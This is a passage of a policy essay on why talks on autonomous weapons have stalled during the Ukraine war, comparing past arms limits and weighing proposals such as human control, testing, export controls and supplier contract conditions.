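In the table, this would lower A's result from 3 to 1 when both armies limit their weapons. A would then prefer a war in which both deploy, which gives it 2, and would refuse a mutual limit even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. Wartime agreement may therefore be even less likely than the prisoner's dilemma implies, because A does not want a mutual limit, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both armies want one but fail to reach it.

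Dasdan's main evidence is that drone production grew enormously despite years of talks about weapons. This is weak evidence that war overrides regulation, because the CCW talks concern autonomous weapons and people still fly most of the drones in Ukraine. The growth therefore did not break or bypass any proposed rule. Dasdan accepts that the war cannot show whether an agreement to limit drones would have held, because Russia and Ukraine had none.

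Wartime pressure to automate helps explain why use has outrun the talks. In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners who train AI models, and its defence minister said that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle". A minister who believes this will not want to wait until 2028 for a draft text. By then, engineers at the front could have gone through about 17 more design cycles.

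ABC News reports that fully autonomous weapons have not been widely rolled out, although activists claim that drones capable of striking independently have appeared in a few conflicts. Wartime use has outrun the talks mainly in precursors to such weapons, such as terminal guidance and target recognition. Governments could still agree on rules before mass adoption, although they have less time than they did in 2013.

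### Opposition that began before the invasion

The talks went little better before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which suggests that war is not the main obstacle. The Sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), and ended without a mandate to negotiate. That month the United States was already proposing a non-binding code of conduct instead of a treaty, and Russia was saying that existing law was enough.

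The talks have moved slightly faster since the invasion. Over the previous eight years, the parties produced guiding principles, and in the next five they produced a three-year mandate, a draft text and an agreement to write an instrument. The war may have increased support for binding rules among countries that are not fighting. Mills reports that supporters cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

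This comparison does not rule out that the war influenced the opponents. Without the war, Russia might have accepted the word "negotiate", or the United States might have cared less about keeping pace with its rivals. But powerful states want to avoid limits on promising weapons even when they are not fighting, and these governments gave much the same reasons before and after 2022. The war therefore probably hardened opposition that already existed.

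### One objection is enough

The CCW decides by consensus, so this opposition is enough to block a proposal, and even one government can do so alone. If each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal and decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99^128, or only about 28%. This isn't a forecast, because real governments influence one another and most do not want to be the only one objecting.

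Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's report that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. The parties adopted a protocol in 2003, but it deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war. So the CCW's long inaction includes many years when its most powerful members were not fighting one another.

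Defenders of the consensus rule can reply that a treaty needs the states that own the weapons to join. Under majority voting, the conference would very likely have launched negotiations, but Russia, the United States and Israel could have refused to join the resulting treaty. Ukraine would then have had a strong reason to stay out too. The consensus rule therefore explains the lack of a treaty mandate much better than it explains why armies keep automating their weapons. Løvold thinks supporters should now pursue rules outside the CCW. That would avoid the veto, but the same states could still refuse to join.

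### Where does an autonomous weapon begin?

Drones usually gain autonomy one function at a time, and each step looks like a small improvement to an accepted weapon. This makes it hard to say when a drone has become an autonomous weapon.

The pilot of an FPV drone might select a truck and then lose the radio link. If the truck passes under some trees, the software might lose it, then lock on to a truck that comes out on the other side, and the drone would attack. The pilot selected the target if it is the same truck, but the software did if it is a different one. The drone and its program are identical in both cases, and its designers may not have intended to build an autonomous weapon.

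Negotiators were still struggling with this kind of problem 12 years after the talks began. The documents for 2025 include two revisions of the draft's definition, made on consecutive days in September, and further thoughts from the chair a day later on the "critical functions" of autonomous weapons.

But the lack of a precise definition did not decide the result in November 2026. Most governments were willing to negotiate without one, and Russia reportedly objected to negotiating and to including prohibitions. A government that wants to delay can always ask for more work on the definition. The vagueness matters more at the front, where an army can move towards autonomy without making a decision it would have to defend in Geneva.

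Powerful states' opposition and veto therefore explain the slow talks better than war does. War matters more in explaining why the technology moved so quickly in the meantime.

### Could cheaper fighting lead to more wars?

Some people fear that the gap will widen through a feedback loop in which a war makes unmanned machines cheap and familiar, the machines make the next war easier to start, and that war spreads them further. Evidence from Ukraine supports the first step. The most developed argument for the second step is in *Blood and robots* (2019), where the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that replacing soldiers with machines will make conflict more frequent but less decisive.

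He starts from a standard theory of why wars happen. Fighting brings losses to both sides, so two governments that agree on who would win can both do better by settling beforehand. They fight when they disagree about the likely result and the expected losses are too small to make them compromise anyway.

For example, suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, while B puts A's chance at 45%. A will accept any deal that gives it at least 50 (60 minus 10), and B will concede up to 55 (45 plus 10), so they can settle on any amount between 50 and 55. The table shows what happens as machines change the costs.

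| | A's cost | B's cost | A accepts at least | B concedes up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers on both sides | 10 | 10 | 50 | 55 | Deal |
| Machines on both sides | 5 | 5 | 55 | 50 | War |
| Machines that mainly help B defend | 15 | 5 | 45 | 50 | Deal |

Gartzke expects wars fought with machines to be less decisive. A government that risks only machines reveals little about how much it cares about the outcome, and it can build more if it loses them. He points out that months of bombing did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. He also expects more attacks on civilians, because an enemy that cannot reach soldiers will look for other people to hurt. The deaths of 18 Americans in Mogadishu helped persuade President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia, but losing 18 robots probably would not have.

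One reply, listed in the last row of the table, is that cheap drones can deter an attack if they raise the attacker's costs by more than they lower the defender's. Ukraine's drones have made it very dangerous to gather troops for an assault, and a government considering an invasion elsewhere might take note. But drones can deter an attacker only if it believes in the defence beforehand, and drones stored in a warehouse may be less convincing than an army it can see.

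Gartzke accepts that some weaker opponents will give in rather than fight an army of machines. He writes that automation should mainly "relocate contests", bringing peace to some places and force to others. This partly conflicts with his broader claim that wars will become more frequent. The theory gives good reasons to expect both effects but does not show which is larger.

Machines can also save lives directly, as when a ground robot brings back a wounded soldier. Whether they reduce the total number of deaths depends on how long the war lasts. If a war kills 5,000 people a month for a year, 60,000 die. If machines halve the monthly deaths but the war lasts three years, 90,000 die. A commander deciding how to supply a trench tonight can't do much about the length of the war and should still send the robot.

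Ukraine is a poor test of Gartzke's argument. Russia invaded before small drones became mass weapons, so the drones did not make it more willing to go to war, and both armies still lose soldiers in large numbers. The long stalemate fits his prediction of indecisive fighting, but evenly matched armies can reach a stalemate without robots.

His argument also implies that the Geneva talks would do little to stop war from becoming easier to start, even if they produced a treaty requiring human control. He wrote mainly about remotely piloted machines, which keep soldiers out of danger whether a person or a program chooses the target. Such a treaty could prevent some unlawful or mistaken attacks, but a government could obey it fully and still fight with hardly any of its own soldiers at risk.

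## Which rules can hold during a war?

A limit on autonomous weapons would matter most when an army is losing and has a strong reason to break it. Armies abandoned some earlier limits within days of going to war but kept others through years of fighting, so this history gives some idea of which rules can hold.

### Four earlier limits

In 1936 the main naval powers agreed in London that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before moving everyone aboard to safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Germany accepted the rule the same year. But a submarine that obeyed it had to surface, where it lost its main advantage, surprise, and was slow and fragile. It was also too cramped to take on survivors. A German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia* without warning on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. Germany dropped its remaining restrictions over the next year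 or so, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Violations were obvious, because ships failed to arrive and survivors described the attacks. But the threat of retaliation was weak, because Britain and Japan depended on imports by sea far more than Germany and the United States did. The countries with the most to gain from breaking the rule therefore had less to lose if the enemy broke it too.

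The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but let states keep stocks, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States all held gas during the Second World War and did not use it against one another on the battlefield, though Germany murdered huge numbers of people with gas in its camps. Masks had made gas less effective against trained troops, and commanders could use high explosive instead. Each side also knew that the other could retaliate with gas. Ethiopia and China could not, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s after ratifying the protocol, while Japan used it in China. Fear of retaliation therefore probably restrained armies more than the treaty did.

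The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had put them into regular use. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not those that measure distance or guide bombs. Armies gave up little, since they could still shoot enemy soldiers or legally dazzle them temporarily. The ban has held, but no army has badly needed the weapon, so this is weak evidence that a ban on a useful weapon would hold.

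The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the closest existing treaty to what campaigners want for autonomous weapons. It bans mines that a person sets off by stepping on or touching them, but allows mines that a soldier detonates by remote control and mines meant for vehicles. So it separates weapons by who triggers them and by whether they target people.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice between June and August 2025 that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025). All five cited the danger from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

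Withdrawal from the treaty takes effect after six months, but a country at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. The drafters presumably wanted to hold states to the treaty when they would be most tempted to use mines. The clause also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as these five did.

Ukraine announced its withdrawal in June 2025, too late to leave under the clause. UN News (2025) reports that the Ukrainian government says it can instead "suspend" some obligations during the war. The Landmine Monitor, which tracks the treaty, disputes this and found signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. Landmine Monitor (2025) adds that the United States sent Ukraine anti-personnel mines in 2024, ending its 32-year halt on exports. Russia never joined the treaty and uses mines widely,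 so Ukraine's compliance would not restrain Russia. The treaty still had 162 parties in 2026, and the countries that have left are mainly those whose governments most fear an invasion.

| Rule | Military usefulness | Detecting violations | Fear of retaliation | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, 1936 | Very high | Easy | Weak | Poor | Collapsed |
| Poison gas, 1925 | Moderate | Easy | Strong between major powers | High explosive | Largely kept on Second World War battlefields |
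| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | Fairly easy, from injuries | Weak | Rifles, dazzling lasers | Kept |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | High for a small army facing invasion | Fairly easy, since mines stay in the ground | Weak against Russia | Partial | Five states left |

A simple rule combines the four tests. Let *G* be what an army gains by breaking the limit instead of using the best lawful substitute, *d* the chance that the enemy notices, and *R* the harm the enemy would do in return. The army has a selfish reason to comply when

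*G* < *dR*

The submarine rule failed because breaking it brought a large gain and retaliation did little harm, although violations were almost certain to be detected. Using gas offered a smaller gain and risked heavy retaliation. The main difficulty with autonomous weapons is that violations may go unnoticed. If the enemy would notice only one in ten, the harm from retaliation has to be more than ten times the gain to deter violations.

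The inequality leaves out conscience and the opinion of allies, which also restrain armies. It does allow for rules that an army should follow whatever the enemy does, because breaking them would mostly endanger its own soldiers, making *G* negative.

### Testing the main proposals

One clear advantage of a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is that armies already have a good substitute in FPV drones flown by human pilots. Software that recognises people is also unreliable, so armies would not yet give up much. However, few vehicles now come near the front in Ukraine, so an autonomous drone that could attack only vehicles would find few targets. If the recognition software improves, the ban will resemble the landmine treaty more than the ban on blinding lasers.

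Requiring human control can mean that a person must choose the target, or that a person must be able to watch the attack and call it off until the last second. The main advantage of terminal guidance is that it works under jamming. A rule requiring continuous supervision would remove that advantage, much as the 1936 rule removed the submarine's surprise, and armies would probably break it just as quickly. Requiring a person to choose the target is a much smaller burden, because in Ukraine people usually do so already.

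Limits on area, duration and target type give a weapon fewer chances to make mistakes. Suppose there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre, and a drone's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 50 for a military one. A drone that searches 2 square kilometres has about a 4% chance of finding a vehicle that it would wrongly attack. If it searches 200 square kilometres, the chance is 98%. A longer search increases the risk because new vehicles keep arriving.

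The same limits protect an army's own trucks, so *G* is small or negative for a drone with a few minutes of battery life. *G* is much larger for the long-range drones that search for targets along supply roads, and their owners would resist a tight limit. Restricting a weapon to a narrow type of target isn't enough by itself to protect friendly forces. Automated air defences attack only aircraft and missiles, yet American Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft in 2003.

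Legal review and testing before use are probably the most durable of the proposals. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions already requires the countries that joined it to check whether each new weapon is lawful. An army also wants to know that a drone will not attack its own side, so it has a reason to test even if the enemy does not. But if designs change every six weeks and a full review takes four, soldiers can use each approved version for only two weeks before the next one is ready. Wartime reviewers would have to retest only the functions that an update changes, and accept that they will miss some unexpected effects.

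### Why software is hard to inspect

Older arms-control treaties mostly relied on counting large objects, such as missile silos, which are visible from satellites and take months to build. But a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous weapon may differ only in whether the software waits for a pilot to confirm the target. An army could remove that step from thousands of drones overnight with a software update, and restore it before an inspection.

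Checking more drones would not solve this, because an inspection shows only what software the drones carry on the day of the visit. If 5% of an army's drones carried a forbidden program that day, inspectors who examined just 60 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is an easy inspection by the standards of nuclear arms control.

Inspectors could instead record a digital fingerprint of the approved program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program. A tamper-resistant chip in each drone could then block any other software from running. This would work only if the army allowed such chips and did not build other drones without them. Somebody would also have to establish what the approved program does in untested situations. Neither Ukraine nor Russia would show its code to the other during the war, because the code would reveal how to deceive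 the drones.

CSIS argues that software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without an operator. This is logical, because the decision to attack may be made on a server many miles from the target. Including such software would make a treaty more complete, but compliance would be even harder to check.

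Outsiders already find it hard to say what armies have deployed. The same CSIS paper states that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission alone, and that Russia's V2U attack drone comes closest. It then states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Careful definitions could reconcile these statements, but a treaty could not rely on its readers to supply them.

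Records are more promising than inspections. A drone or its control station can log who selected a target, when, and what the camera showed. Investigators could examine the logs after an attack on civilians. An army could still delete or forge them, so logs would do more to help a government control its own forces than to reassure its enemy.

### The Pentagon's directive

Governments can also make rules for themselves. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Instead, it requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions for some defensive systems.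 *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

The directive requires human judgement, which a commander might exercise by choosing the area and the kind of target before launch. It does not require a human to stay "in the loop", although American officers often say that one will. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The directive is therefore designed to allow exceptions in wartime, which may help it to survive but makes it a weaker limit. Legislative text from the U.S. Congress requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration.

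In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered in June that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed in early September, and late that month the Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the government had still not published a new version, so the 2023 text was the latest available.

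According to the same report, which cites the Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats cut safeguards from the expert group's text on the last day of its September session. They deleted requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", and that a person review targets AI identifies before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. Several of the deleted safeguards resemble clauses in the Pentagon's own directive. Washington probably opposed them because it can rewrite or waive its own rule, while an international rule would give other governments a say in how it fights. A senior diplomat told the Reuters journalist Olivia Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

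Congress could make the directive harder to change. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would write the review process into law and require ways for operators to supervise a weapon and stop it. It would also require records of how the weapon selected its targets and a central file of failures and near misses. Which drones comply would depend partly on how officials interpret the requirement that operators be able to stop an attack. If it means a constant link, a guided FPV drone under jamming would not comply. A drone that ends its attack when it loses its target, or after a set time, might meet the requirement. The Pentagon's testing office would set the standard in practice, and the 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

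### Ukrainian practice, export controls and suppliers

Ukraine relies more on habit than on a detailed public rule. CSIS reports that a typical FPV attack by either army takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to strike. This practice has lasted through the war because it also prevents waste and attacks on friendly troops. But an army short of soldiers will want to use fewer people for each attack. A commander who approves one attack every ten minutes can look closely at each, but if software offers a new target every 20 seconds, the commander may do little more than press a button while still formally making the decision.

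Export controls on dual-use parts don't require the enemy's agreement, so governments can tighten them during a war. They work better against specialised parts, such as the sensors in thermal cameras, than against ordinary chips. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone contained a computer module from the American company Nvidia, despite sanctions.

Controls also have to raise prices a lot to change what armies buy. Even if they tripled the price of the cheapest guidance module, the cost per hit in the earlier example would rise from about $1,100 to $1,800, still less than the $2,300 for unguided drones. A customs officer also can't tell whether a camera and a chip will help a drone follow a target that a pilot chose or find its own. Controls can disrupt production, as China's restrictions on parts show, but they are a poor way to separate autonomous weapons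 from other drones.

Suppliers can set conditions in their contracts. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary had ordered suppliers in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use", the Arms Control Association reports, and on 27 February the Pentagon rejected the company's limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the decision a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label, according to Hoodline's *Trump Fast Tracks Military AI Vows It Will Not Trample Rights* (2026).

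The president's June memorandum went further, telling agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with exceptions of up to a year. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns.

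The government has a good reason to stop a supplier from switching off software during a battle, but this is a weaker reason to refuse limits that both sides agree on before signing a contract. Still, contract limits seem to be among the least durable safeguards in a war, because an army can hire a less demanding supplier. They also have no effect on drones that run open-source software, as many of Ukraine's do.

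### Would narrower limits be enough?

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he argued that a total ban is unrealistic because armies have strong military reasons to want these weapons, but that narrower safeguards are possible. His 2018 book *Army of None* discusses several, including a ban on only those weapons that target people, and "rules of the road", such as letting an unmanned vehicle fire only if it is fired on first.

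Scharre worries particularly that two armies of autonomous weapons might escalate a fight too fast for anyone to intervene, much as automated trading has caused sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges now pause trading when prices move too fast. The interview summary calls such "circuit breakers" vital, but Scharre concedes that nobody has a good way to call a timeout in a war. Weapons that shut down after a fixed time might be the nearest equivalent, since they do not need the enemy's cooperation during a crisis.

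Kyle Bogosian is more pessimistic, arguing in an essay from about 2017 that arms control seems to work only when the weapons are not vital to national security. The submarine rule supports this. Gas is a partial exception, because the major powers thought it important enough to stockpile but still held back from using it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, makes the best opposing case in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. The essay does not propose a total ban. It describes automated ship defences as uncontroversial and treats weapons that attack military vehicles as less worrying than those that attack people, so its main demand is close to one of Scharre's narrower options.

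The disagreement is more about whether softer safeguards, such as testing and human supervision, would last. Commanders want predictable weapons, but an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon. Once autonomous weapons fight each other, each side has a reason to make its own faster and less predictable. Testing and supervision would then put an army at a disadvantage, so armies would gradually weaken them. A ban on a whole category of weapons might be easier to maintain than a standard such as "appropriate" judgement, which each army can interpret loosely.

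The essay also argues that powerful states have selfish reasons to agree, because small, cheap killer drones would suit terrorists and poor governments far better than nuclear bombs. Its example is a drone that costs $100 and kills its target half the time. Doubling the cost to allow for delivery gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The $100 price is speculative. Today's guided FPVs cost about $1,100 per hit, so 100,000 hits would cost $220 million with the same allowance for delivery. They would also need a vast number of operators. If software replaced the operators, the drones would still be dangerous at that price.

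This argument gives strong reason to want a ban but less reason to expect armies to obey it. Major powers agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 partly because they feared that others would acquire them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining. Forbidden software would be easier to hide than a laboratory. A ban on targeting people could still discourage open sales and give officers a reason to refuse an order, but it would need the narrower safeguards as well.

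### What could start before the fighting stops

Ukraine and Russia can each adopt measures that protect their own troops without negotiating. Each could test its software, set time and area limits, and require a person to choose targets wherever friendly soldiers might be nearby. Governments that pay for Ukraine's drones could also require records of how each target was selected. That requirement would not limit Russia, but it would do little to weaken Ukraine on the battlefield.

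Enemies sometimes make narrow deals when each can quickly see whether the other is complying. Russia and Ukraine have exchanged thousands of prisoners, and an agreement that let grain ships leave Ukrainian ports lasted a year from July 2022. A similar deal might protect ground robots that carry wounded soldiers, since drone cameras would record any attack. But the same robot may carry ammunition on its way to the front, so each army would suspect the other of abusing the protection.

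Countries outside the war can agree on more rules than those fighting it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the Senate committee's draft would put a version of this into American law. No army needs to automate these decisions to hold a trench, so the war gives countries little reason to oppose the rule.

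A verified ban on weapons that target people probably has to wait for peace. Inspectors would need access to factories, software and control stations, and an army under attack would fear the information might reach its enemy. For example, states promised in 1925 not to use poison gas, but they did not agree to destroy their stocks under inspection until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, after the Cold War.

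Even a ceasefire in Ukraine might not be enough to make weapons rules hold, since Finland and Poland were at peace when they left the landmine treaty. That treaty lets members leave after six months' notice. The negotiators who are to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 could require two years instead, so that a government could not escape the rules just as an invasion began to look likely. Some governments would probably refuse to join on those terms.
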